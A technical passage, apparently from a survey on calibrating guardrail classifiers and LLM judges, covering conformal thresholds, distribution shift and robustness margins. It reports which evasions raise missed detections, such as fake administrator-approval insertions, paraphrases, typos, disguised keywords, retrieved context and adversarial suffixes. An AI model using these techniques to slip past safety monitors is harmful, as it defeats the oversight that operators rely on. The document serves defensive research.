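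Prompted judges are built to follow instructions, so instructions in the text they score can mislead them, a weakness that fine-tuned detectors don't share. Biswas added a short message addressed to the classifier to about 210 malicious inputs. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then missed 31 inputs it had caught before and caught 10 it had missed. Prompt Guard 2 86M and ProtectAI-v2 still caught everything they had caught before, plus 108 and 104 more inputs respectively, probably because the message contained the commanding language they associate with injections.

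A rewrite that evades one classifier can be flagged by another, so an attacker who knows which one is running has an advantage. This is a good reason to assume that the attacker knows the scoring function. Because a rewrite's effect can differ between classifiers, a test with a single rewrite can also make a classifier look safer than it is.

### One insertion, eleven judges

Ray also used the 35 AgentDojo violations from the calibration test to measure how far a fixed insertion shifts the scores of prompted judges. Before looking at the results, Ray chose the insertion, a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action. The threshold was 0.5 for every judge. The judges again received only the instructions, so there was no tool call for the insertion to change.

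The table gives the number of violations each judge missed. Ray widened the 95% intervals so that they hold for all eleven judges at once.

| Judge | Missed before (of 35) | Missed after (of 35) | Change in miss rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4 | 25 | +60 (39 to 81) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 28 | +57 (37 to 77) |
| Command A | 8 | 26 | +51 (29 to 74) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9 | 26 | +49 (26 to 71) |
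| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 27 | +49 (27 to 70) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5 | 21 | +46 (22 to 69) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5 | 18 | +37 (16 to 58) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10 | 17 | +20 (3 to 37) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 7 | +9 (−8 to 25) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 5 | −11 (−29 to 6) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5 | −14 (−30 to 1) |

The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges. For the other three, the interval for the change includes zero, so the test is inconclusive. Larger models were not reliably safer. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was affected about as much as Qwen2.5, with 7 billion.

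A claim of approval is relevant to a judge deciding whether an action is authorized, because the action might be fine if the claim were true. The judge makes a mistake when it accepts the claim from text that anyone could have written. Claude Code's classifier made a similar mistake when it interpreted users' remarks as consent they hadn't given.

The three inconclusive results probably have different explanations. Llama 3.1 8B was the worst of Ray's 23 judges at ranking violations above compliant items, with an AUC of 0.66. A judge that responds only weakly to the content of an instruction may also respond weakly to an insertion, but that isn't useful robustness. The two Claude models missed fewer violations after the insertion, possibly because they treated an unsupported claim of approval as suspicious. They could still be vulnerable to other wording. In a side test, Ray used the most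 effective of several insertions on the 25 violations that Claude Opus 4.5 had caught, and the miss rate rose by 28 points. Ray treats this result with caution because the judge's own scores determined both which violations were included and the threshold.

All eleven judges date from 2024 or 2025, and several of their developers have since released newer models. The Claude results suggest that newer judges may not share the weakness, but the side test suggests that they may. The experiment covers only one insertion and one threshold. A different insertion of the same length could have a larger effect, so the result is a lower limit on the robustness margin at θ = 0.5.

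### Crossings that need no attacker

Ordinary variation in wording can also move a score across the threshold. Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on answers Qwen 1.5 4B had written to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless remarks about minority groups. Qwen also paraphrased each answer and discarded the paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning. Pinneri and Louizos then counted how often at least one remaining paraphrase changed a guard model's label at a threshold of 0.5.

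They grouped the answers by the original score. In the convention used here, where a high score means high risk, "confidently unsafe" covers scores of at least 0.75 and "confidently safe" covers scores of at most 0.25. These are the rates before any training to make the models more consistent:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | In between | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
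| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Paraphrasing flipped even confident labels, which is more surprising than frequent flips among scores near the threshold. Between 36% and 75% of the answers a model had confidently labeled unsafe were labeled safe in at least one paraphrase, while fewer than 1% of the confidently safe answers flipped. An attacker wants flips from unsafe to safe.

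These figures are good evidence that scores are unstable, but weak evidence about how many real violations would get through. The groups are based on the guard model's own classifications, so some of the "unsafe" answers were probably harmless and the paraphrase corrected a false alarm. In one example, a guard model gave two polite refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41, so a "safe" label flipped. The chance of at least one flip also grows with the number of paraphrases. Round values such as 50.0% and 75.0% suggest that some groups contained very few answers. Some of the paraphrases probably also changed the meaning, given how the equivalence check performed on the human-rated pairs.

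She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, avoided most of these problems by adding text around the request without changing the request itself. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the model's input. They added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries. The queries remained harmful, so any change in a guardrail's verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" was a new miss.

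Across five guardrails, the added passages changed between 3% and 24% of the labels, with an average of 10.9%. On average, 72% of the changes were new misses and the rest were new catches. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with 24% of its labels changed. About nine in ten of those changes were new misses, or roughly one harmful query in five.

A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes, so input length is unlikely to be the main reason. The relevance of the passages didn't explain much either, since replacing the retrieved passages with random ones led to fewer changes for three of the guardrails but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2. Like ProtectAI-v2 in Biswas's experiment, these models often rated a harmful text as less risky when it appeared next to harmless prose.

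The guardrails were also unstable when they checked a model's answers instead of users' questions. On average, 8.4% of their labels changed when they were shown the retrieved passages. She and colleagues examined 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct label with a wrong one. A guardrail's stability on questions didn't predict its stability on answers. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was the second most stable of the five on questions and the least stable on answers.

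Misspellings are an even more ordinary variation. Bassani and Sanchez made five misspelled versions of each of their 100 unsafe prompts, one for each type of typing error. They put one typo in each keyword and chose wrong letters from neighboring keys to imitate real mistakes. Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded of the models, missed 1% of the original prompts and between 6% and 13% of the misspelled ones, depending on the type of error. For 20% of the prompts, it missed at least one of the five versions. For the other ten models outside the Granite family, that figure was between 24% and 56%.

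Disguising the keywords, for example by removing vowels or splitting words, was more effective. When each prompt was disguised with the most effective of six techniques, those same 11 models missed between 30% and 69% of the prompts. The hand-written indirect versions raised the miss rate of all 15 models, to between 3% and 9% for the Granite models and between 21% and 51% for the rest. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose from 1% to 32%. The original prompts were explicit and clearly dangerous, and Bassani and Sanchez expect the models to do worse on subtler ones.

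People make typos and use euphemisms without trying to fool anyone. If these variants are as common in the calibration sample as in later traffic, the threshold already allows for the misses they cause. An attacker changes that proportion by choosing a low-scoring version of each violation. The gap between 13% for the most damaging single type of typo and 20% for the best of five is a small example of the effect of that choice.

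## Why a calibrated threshold does not carry over to new data

If an attacker submits the lowest-scoring version of each violation, the violations in deployment differ from those in the calibration sample. A new group of users or a new document format can also make the inputs differ. In each case, the error rates change even though the threshold θ stays the same.

### The step that fails

The union bound for a whole episode still holds under attack, because adding up probabilities requires no assumption about where the violations come from. The other step in the proof relies on exchangeability to keep the average miss rate at or below δ/H. As Ray notes, that step is no longer justified when an attacker changes the inputs at deployment.

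In the earlier example of 20 decisions, each with a target miss rate of 0.5%, an attack that raises the miss rate to 5% raises the bound on the chance of an unsafe episode from 10% to 100%, which makes the bound uninformative. If every step is a violation and the misses are independent, the actual chance is 64%.

An attacker can exceed a threshold's calibrated miss rate without using unusual inputs. If the threshold is set at the fifth smallest of 99 violation scores, a new violation from the same distribution gets through 5% of the time. Suppose an attacker writes ten versions of one violation, and each version's score is an independent draw from that distribution. Any single version still gets through 5% of the time, but the lowest-scoring of the ten gets through about 39% of the time, because selecting it by score means it is no longer exchangeable with the calibration sample.

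A change in the mix of violations has a similar effect. In one set of tests by Biswas, the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 10% of injections that planted misinformation in a document and 83% of those that made the assistant answer in another language. The threshold was the same for both, though there were only 30 injections of each type. At those rates, the overall miss rate is 17% if nine in ten violations are misinformation and the rest are language injections, and 76% if the proportions are reversed.

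Even traffic that looks stable may not be exchangeable. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that real traffic is correlated over time, because long conversations and spikes produce runs of similar inputs. A sample from one busy afternoon may contain hundreds of inputs but only a few independent conversations.

### One threshold, five test sets

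To see how far error rates move, Biswas chose a threshold for each of three prompt-injection detectors and kept it fixed. Each threshold was the 99th percentile of the detector's scores on 399 harmless prompts: 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 0.021 for the smaller one. Biswas later did the same with Qwen2.5-7B as a judge. Its score was the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the next word when asked whether the input contained an injection.

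The test sets were:

- direct injections, from the same public collection as the harmless prompts
- documents with scams or misinformation planted in them
- documents with hijacks, which are instructions that change how the assistant answers without adding harmful content
- jailbreaks, which try to talk a chatbot out of its rules
- the harmless prompts with injection vocabulary from the previous section.

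Each cell gives the miss rate followed by the false-block rate, in percent. Both document sets use the same harmless documents.

| Test set | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M | Qwen2.5-7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8 / 1.0 | 53.2 / 1.0 | 83.7 / 1.0 | 31.2 / 1.0 |
| Harmful text in documents | 65.0 / 39.7 | 21.7 / 14.5 | 90.0 / 2.7 | 46.7 / 0.1 |
| Hijacks in documents | 69.3 / 39.7 | 69.3 / 14.5 | 96.7 / 2.7 | 80.5 / 0.1 |
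| Jailbreaks | 13.6 / 1.3 | 1.0 / 16.6 | 8.3 / 19.6 | 8.1 / 8.8 |
| Harmless prompts with trigger words | – / 46.0 | – / 19.2 | – / 13.0 | – / 2.9 |

The three detectors' miss rates range from 1.0% to 96.7%. They are high even on direct injections, where nothing had changed, because Biswas set the thresholds on compliant inputs, which doesn't limit misses. The table therefore doesn't directly show a miss-rate guarantee failing.

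The reported results are enough to work out one case. Suppose an operator had calibrated the larger Prompt Guard model on the 396 jailbreaks with a 5% target. The conformal rule would have set θ to the 19th smallest score. Only four jailbreaks scored below 0.004, so θ would have been at least 0.004. The model misses 69% of hijacks at a threshold of 0.004, so it would have missed at least that share despite a valid 5% guarantee for jailbreaks.

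The shift can also reduce missed attacks. The same model missed fewer attacks when they involved harmful text in documents than when they were direct injections, probably because it responds to harmful wording. But at the same threshold, it also blocked 14.5% of harmless documents instead of 1%.

Biswas also found that the missed attacks had scores close to zero. The study measures severity as the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the score. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 on every test set with at least ten misses, but this follows largely from the low threshold. A missed attack must score below θ, so when θ is 0.004 the severity can't be lower than 0.996. Biswas therefore checked the scores directly and found that the missed attacks averaged roughly 0.001 to 0.007, two to thirty times lower than the threshold.

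If the operator sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer, such as inputs scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, the reviewer will never see an attack that scored 0.001. To include that attack, the operator would have to extend the review band down to scores that many compliant inputs also receive.

### A misplaced threshold or a lost ranking

Moving a threshold that has stopped working can help if the classifier still tends to score attacks above harmless inputs. On hijacks, the Qwen judge missed 80.5% of attacks, but its AUC was 0.909, so it still usually ranked a hijack above a harmless document. It also blocked only 0.1% of harmless documents, a tenth of what the operator had allowed. Scores were lower overall on this test set, so the threshold set on direct prompts was too high. Lowering it somewhat would catch more hijacks while keeping false blocks within the allowed rate.

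Biswas attributes this purely to the threshold, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. An AUC of 0.909 doesn't determine how many attacks a judge catches at a 1% false-block rate, and the study doesn't report the judge's miss rate at a new threshold. OpenAI's default judge had a similar AUC but caught no attacks at a 1% false-block rate.

ProtectAI-v2 failed differently, doing worse than chance at telling the same hijacks from harmless documents. Its AUC was 0.424, so a hijack was more likely to score below a harmless document than above it. At the frozen threshold, it blocked 31% of the hijacks and 40% of the harmless documents.

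Biswas then reset the threshold using the harmless documents, aiming for the same 1% false-block rate. For ProtectAI-v2, θ rose to 1.000 and the miss rate rose from 69.3% to 99.3%. The larger Prompt Guard model's miss rate rose from 69.3% to 96.0%, and the smaller one missed everything. Much of what these detectors had caught at the old thresholds was caught only because they blocked too many documents. When a classifier's scores no longer rank harmful documents above harmless ones, the operator needs to replace the classifier or retrain it on new data to separate them.

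A detector can also have a high AUC and still catch almost no attacks at a correctly set threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a chatbot's internal activations. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half benign and half malicious. The paper set MTK's threshold to block 5% of real users' harmless prompts, then tested it on an attack that adds a machine-optimized suffix to a harmful request. With Llama 3 as the chatbot, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 on this attack but caught 0.2% of the attack prompts.

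The two numbers are consistent because an AUC of 0.918 means that these attacks scored higher than about 92% of harmless prompts on average. At a threshold that blocks 5% of harmless prompts, an attack is blocked only if it scores higher than about 95% of them. If the attacks all score near the 92nd percentile, nearly every one gets through.

With Llama 2 as the chatbot, MTK had an AUC of 0.942, but the attack scores were bunched together. It caught 11.4% of the attacks when it blocked 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it blocked 7.6%. A small change in the threshold, or a small drift in the scores of harmless prompts, would switch MTK between catching all the attacks and missing most of them. Another detector in the study, HiddenDetect, had an AUC of 0.090 on the same attack with Llama 3. It usually ranked attacks as less suspicious than harmless prompts, and no reasonable threshold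 would fix this.

Tehabsim and colleagues also measured the effect of the suffix itself, using 850 different harmful requests. With Llama 3, MTK caught 96.9% of the requests without the suffix and 0.7% with it. With Llama 2 the figures were 93.5% and 11.2%, while with Mistral it caught at least 99% either way. The attackers reused published suffixes designed to make chatbots comply, not to fool MTK. An operator who had measured only the 3% miss rate on plain requests with Llama 3 would have had no warning that adding a suffix would raise it to 99%.

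A detector can get worse at ranking attacks above harmless prompts without an attacker changing anything. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. At a 5% false-block rate, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model caught 94.5% of attacks from the sources it had trained on, but 52.2% on a mix of harmful requests and ordinary instructions from other sources. Each figure comes from that test set's own ROC curve, which amounts to setting the threshold separately for each set, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the drop. However, the familiar test set had only 40 harmless prompts, so its 5% rate corresponds to two prompts.

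They also tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner that uses ProtectAI-v2. On a test set whose harmless prompts contained injection vocabulary, it caught no attacks at a 1% false-block rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. On a more conventional injection benchmark, it caught more attacks at both rates than the detectors they compared it with. A detector's ranking on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of its ranking on another.

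### How pooled calibration error hides missed attacks

Operators sometimes check a classifier's probability calibration before trusting its scores. The standard measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, they group inputs into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of violations, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of inputs. Biswas calls the result the pooled error when the calculation includes both violations and compliant inputs.

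Biswas proves that this measure can be close to zero while a detector confidently misses attacks. Let pᵢ be the score of input i, and let yᵢ be 1 for a violation and 0 for a compliant input. With N inputs, the pooled error can be written as

E = (1/N) × Σ over bins | Σ over inputs i in the bin of (pᵢ − yᵢ) |.

If m missed attacks that all scored near zero were relabeled as compliant, each of their labels would change from 1 to 0. The sums inside the bins would change by a total of m, so E would change by at most m/N. These attacks therefore add at most m/N to the error, however confident the classifier was. For example, ten missed attacks among 10,000 inputs add at most 0.001. If the number of compliant inputs grows and m stays the same, the contribution shrinks toward zero.

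The clearest example is the larger Prompt Guard model on harmful text in documents. Its error on the attacks was 0.907, but its pooled error was 0.062, which looks acceptable, because the test set had only 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. The attacks account for nearly all of the pooled error, since 0.907 × 60/838 is 0.065.

The error on attacks is one minus their average score, so an error of 0.907 means that the attacks scored 0.093 on average. That is far above the threshold of 0.004, and the model missed only 22% of them. The smaller Prompt Guard model had nearly the same pooled error, 0.066, and an error on attacks of 0.982, but it missed 90%. Neither error takes the threshold θ into account, so neither can replace the miss rate.

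A classifier with good probability calibration can still have a large error on attacks. Classifier A from the invented example has a pooled error of 0.04 and an error on violations of 0.26. Some of the violations look just like compliant emails, so a middling score is right for them. A high error on attacks is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

Earlier work had shown that guard models' scores were unreliable as probabilities. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. It measured the gap between a model's confidence in its chosen label and how often that label was correct, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Biswas's. The lowest average gap was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for chatbots' answers, and several models gave most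 of their labels a confidence above 90%.

On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of blocks that were correct.) Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, reduced calibration error on chatbots' answers. But it keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't help when a classifier no longer scores harmful text above safe text.

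### False-block targets drift too

A threshold set on compliant inputs also depends on exchangeability, in this case between the compliant inputs used to set it and new ones. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to block 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to prompts real users had sent to chatbots. They paired four chatbots with five detectors, four based on internal computations and one that measures how improbable the text is.

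On real prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's false-block rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chatbot. The range was 12.4% to 19.8% for a linear probe and 2.6% to 9.8% for HiddenDetect, which drifted least. On the WildChat conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations had false-block rates above 5%, one of them by only 0.2 points.

Chance may explain some of this, since the thresholds came from only 200 Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance alone could push the false-block rate to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. When they recalibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its false-block rate on real prompts was lower than with the Dolly threshold. The main reason is that Dolly prompts scored lower than real ones, so a threshold at their 95th percentile was too low for real users. For MTK and the probe, the benign reference data also included Dolly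 prompts, which may have made new Dolly prompts look especially safe.

Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought the false-block rate close to 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The table gives the linear probe's average detection rate over 12 kinds of attack.

| Chatbot | Threshold from Dolly | Threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 88.0% | 68.3% |
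| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% |

An operator could get the higher figures only by blocking two to four times as many real prompts as intended. At a 1% target, also set on real prompts, no detector of internal computations averaged more than 41.6%.

Changes in format can have the same effect as changes in users. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a rule that flags an agent's replies by their similarity to other text. At calibration, the rule flagged none of 192 legitimate replies for either of two models. When both the request templates and the format of the source material changed, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from the first model and 69 of 192 from the second. The experiment changed templates and formats together, so their effects can't be separated. The calibrated threshold also made the rule miss more real problems for the first model, where it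 found only one of 19, down from 11 at the original threshold.

### Long documents cross the threshold by chance

Longer documents can raise the false-block rate even when the type of text stays the same. Some detectors split a document into short, overlapping windows, score each window, and use the highest score as the document's score. A single window that scores above the threshold then blocks the whole document, and a longer document has more windows that could do so by mistake.

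If each window of a harmless document has probability p of reaching the threshold, and the windows are independent, the probability that at least one of N windows does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, give the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. At a false-block rate of 1% per window, the document has a 98% chance of being blocked. (Four of the 402 windows come from an inserted attack, but the result for the remaining 398 is also 98%.)

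Their windows are 15 words long and start every five words, so neighboring windows share most of their text and aren't independent. The formula still fits their measurements well. They tested 500 harmless documents at each length, cut from the same collection of emails, with θ at 0.5. The last column below shows the formula's result for a rate of 2% per window, chosen here to fit the data.

| Words | Windows | Measured false-block rate | Formula with p = 2% |
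|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 8 | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The detector's AUC was at least 0.9978 at every document length, so it still ranked documents well and the problem was the threshold. A higher threshold for longer documents would fix most of the problem. To get a false-block rate of α on a whole document with N windows, the rate per window has to be 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N). With α at 5%, that is 0.28% per window for a 100-word document and 0.013% for a 2,000-word one.

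Szczepaniak and colleagues also set a threshold to block 5% of emails from the Enron corpus, which had a median length of 200 words, and applied it to other full-length texts. The false-block rate was 46.0% on Wikipedia articles and 83.9% on government reports. When they cut every text to 100 words and calibrated again, the rate was between 3.6% and 8.5% on all the collections. They conclude that length, not subject matter, caused the higher rates. This is mostly convincing, although web pages with about the same median length as the Enron emails had a false-block rate of 17.7%. A few very long pages might explain this, or the detector might rate web pages as more suspicious.

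### Detecting drift and resetting the threshold

Resetting a threshold is easiest when only the classifier has changed. After an update to the underlying model, Shire and Kim rescore a stored set of harmless prompts and choose a new threshold from the new scores. This restores the false-block rate only if the stored prompts come from the population on which the operator validated the old threshold. They also describe a label-free method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among the scores of current traffic. If 3% of traffic scored at or above the old threshold, 3% will score at or above the new one. The method doesn't measure whether that 3% should be blocked, and if attacks become more common, it will still block only 3%.

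One way for an operator to detect a change in the inputs is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If its average error rate across the two groups is b, the total variation distance between their distributions is at least 1 − 2b. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A miss is such an event, so at a fixed θ the miss rate can change by at most the distance between the distributions of old and new violations.

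The test gives a lower limit on the distance, but the operator needs an upper limit. *VX-One* (2026) points out that failing to tell the two groups apart doesn't show that they are exchangeable, because a better classifier might succeed. A drift alarm can also rely on the assumption it is meant to check. The alarm in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* controls false alarms only if normal traffic is exchangeable, so the paper recommends sampling from independent sessions and investigating alarms rather than blocking automatically.

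Measured drift doesn't predict very well how much a classifier's performance will drop. *VX-One* describes a malware classifier whose calibrated predictions were meant to include the correct label for 90% of files. Over the following 12 weeks, the distance between old and new files was at least 0.15 to 0.24, yet the predictions still included the correct label for at least 88.4% of malicious files and more than 90% of harmless ones. Biswas found that a classifier could separate direct injections almost perfectly from each of the three other kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, but the larger Prompt Guard model missed only 1% of jailbreaks.

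Judging by the malware result, gradual change may reduce performance by only a point or two, and regular recalibration can recover some of that. Recalibration works less well against an attacker, who can choose the next rewrite after the operator has set the new θ. To limit the miss rate against such an attacker, the operator needs to know the most that an allowed rewrite could raise it.

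## The robustness margin and what it costs

The robustness margin, written η(ρ;θ), is the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker with budget ρ can cause at threshold θ. If a guardrail misses 5% of violations on ordinary traffic and the margin at its threshold is 0.04, no rewrite within the budget can push the miss rate above 9%. An operator who knows the margin can compensate for it by calibrating to a lower miss target, which raises the false-block rate.

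### Three quantities called a margin

Research on adversarial robustness also uses "margin" for a distance in input space and for a distance in score. The email from the first section scored 0.82 against a threshold of 0.6, so its margin in score is 0.22. If the shortest insertion that brings its score below 0.6 has 12 tokens, its margin in input space is 12 tokens.

In input space, the email is 12 tokens away from getting through. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines the certified radius as the largest distance over which a method can prove that a prediction stays the same. For this email, the radius is at most 11 tokens, and it may well be smaller because a method can fail to certify a stable input.

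The score gap is 0.82 − 0.6 = 0.22, and whether that is enough depends on how far the attacker can lower the score. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol et al., 2025) therefore uses the lowest and highest scores that any input within a given distance of the original can receive. If an attacker with a 16-token budget can lower this email's score to 0.41, the gap is too small.

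Those two distances describe a single input, whereas η describes the whole population of violations. With a 16-token budget the email adds one miss, and η is the share of violations for which the same is true:

η(ρ;θ) = P(lowest reachable score < θ ≤ original score | violation).

The operator wants a large distance but a small η, which is easy to get backwards. Ray writes in one place that CaMeL, an agent design that separates control from untrusted data, raises η, but correctly writes in another that it seeks to reduce η.

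### One margin for every threshold

The margin can vary a lot with θ. Suppose an attacker can lower any violation's score under the hypothetical classifier A by one level, from 0.9 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 0.1.

| θ | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 100% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The uniform margin η̄(ρ) is the largest value of η over all thresholds, here 0.70. On a graph of the share of violations scoring below each threshold θ, the attack raises the curve, and η̄ is the largest vertical gap between the curves before and after the attack.

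Ray's guarantee uses the uniform margin because calibration uses a random sample to pick θ. An operator who has measured η only at θ = 0.5 doesn't know its value at the threshold that calibration will pick.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general result of the same form. However the new data differ from the calibration data, the expected loss rises by at most a sum of total variation distances between each calibration example's distribution and the new example's. But total variation distance counts every change in the text, including changes that don't affect the score. If an attacker inserts a string that never occurs in ordinary records, the distance reaches its maximum of 1 even if no score changes. The uniform margin counts only violations that cross a threshold, so it is never larger than the total variation distance between attacked and unattacked violations and can be far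 smaller.

### The bound on an attacked episode

Suppose the operator calibrates on unattacked violations with a target of δ/H for each decision, and the attacker acts only after deployment. Ray bounds the probability of an unsafe episode in four steps:

1. Hold the calibrated threshold fixed and let r be the guardrail's miss rate on unattacked violations at that threshold.
2. By the definition of the uniform margin, the attack raises the miss rate at any step to at most r + η̄.
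3. By the union bound, the chance that at least one violation gets through in H steps is at most H(r + η̄).
4. Averaged over calibration samples, r is at most δ/H, so the total is at most δ + Hη̄.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the result is

P(unsafe episode) ≤ min(1, δ + Hη̄).

With δ = 0.10 and H = 20, a uniform margin of 0.01 triples the bound from 10% to 30%.

Union bounds are often loose, but Ray uses a construction to show that the factor H is not an artifact of the proof. In this construction, every step of the episode is a violation, the attacker achieves the full margin at the operator's threshold, and the misses are independent. Each violation then gets through with probability x = β + η (capped at 1), where β is the miss rate without an attack. The episode is unsafe with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᴴ, which is close to Hx for small x. The table uses β = 0.005 and H = 20, except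 that in the last column each step also has only a 5% chance of being a violation.

| Margin | Bound | Every step a violation | 5% of steps violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 11.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.005 | 20% | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 26.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 67.7% | 5.4% |

In the worst case, then, risk grows almost in proportion to H. An operator who knew that an episode contains at most M violations on average could multiply by M instead. Assuming this is risky, because an attacker may be able to make the agent propose violations more often.

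### Calibrating to a lower target

The same argument gives the repair. If η̄ is below δ/H, the operator calibrates to the target

τ′ = δ/H − η̄.

The guardrail then misses at most τ′ of unattacked violations on average, and an attack adds at most η̄, so the miss rate under attack is at most δ/H. Summing over H steps gives the original guarantee of δ, which now holds against any attacker who stays within the budget. If η̄ is δ/H or more, no positive target remains and the procedure blocks everything.

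The price is a move along the ROC frontier. Writing roc(β) for the lowest false-block rate attainable at miss rate β, Ray gives the increase in false blocks as

roc(δ/H − η̄) − roc(δ/H).

The frontier is convex, so it gets steeper as the miss target approaches zero, and each further point of margin requires giving up more than the one before.

Ray's synthetic classifier makes the calculation easy. Compliant scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and violation scores follow one with mean 2.5 and the same spread. (A score here can be any number, not just one between 0 and 1.) For a miss target τ, the threshold and false-block rate are

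θ = 2.5 + Φ⁻¹(τ) and false-block rate = 1 − Φ(θ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Take a single decision, H = 1, with δ = 0.10. The fifth column below gives the fewest calibration violations for which the order-statistic rule doesn't block everything. The last gives the average false-block rate for an operator who has only that many.

| Uniform margin | Miss target | θ | False-block rate | Violations needed | False-block rate with that sample |
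|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.22 | 11% | 9 | 19% |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 17% | 16 | 26% |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 43% | 99 | 50% |
| 0.095 | 0.005 | −0.08 | 53% | 199 | 59% |

A margin of 0.04 raises the false-block rate by 6 percentage points. The next 0.05 adds 26 points, and the last 0.005 adds 10 more. With the smallest usable sample, the rule always sets the threshold at the lowest violation score. That score varies a lot from sample to sample, so the last column is higher than the frontier.

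These figures are optimistic for a real judge. The synthetic classifier has an AUC of 0.96, whereas Ray's 23 judges had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.86 on the AgentDojo strings. A judge with a worse frontier starts from a higher false-block rate.

### Twenty decisions instead of one

Long episodes make the condition on the margin much harder to meet. With δ = 0.10 and H = 20, each decision has a miss budget of 0.005, so the uniform margin has to be below 0.005. Even with no margin for attacks, the synthetic classifier blocks 53% of compliant inputs at a target of 0.005. A margin of 0.004 would lower the target to 0.001. Calibration would then require at least 999 violations, and the classifier would block 72% of compliant inputs.

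The measured effects of rewrites far exceed this limit. In Ray's test with one 16-token insertion at θ = 0.5, eight judges had statistically significant increases in miss rate. The smallest increase was 0.200, which is 40 times the limit, and even the lowest end of the eight confidence intervals, 0.027, is more than five times the limit. An increase of 0.200 would also rule out the repair for a single decision with δ = 0.10.

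Ray writes that the experiment can neither certify nor refute margin-aware calibration. This caution is partly right, because the judges saw bare instructions and a judge with more context might be harder to mislead. But a uniform margin is at least as large as the margin at any one threshold, so these eight judges don't appear to meet the condition on the violations Ray tested. The experiment leaves open whether the margin is smaller at a lower threshold that the operator might use.

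In a less formal test on the hand-made tool calls, Ray did calibrate first. A 3-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target missed 3.7% of violations before the attack and 88.9% after the most effective of several rewrites. So a calibrated threshold can also have a very large margin, at least for a small judge.

### Subtracting the margin wastes false blocks

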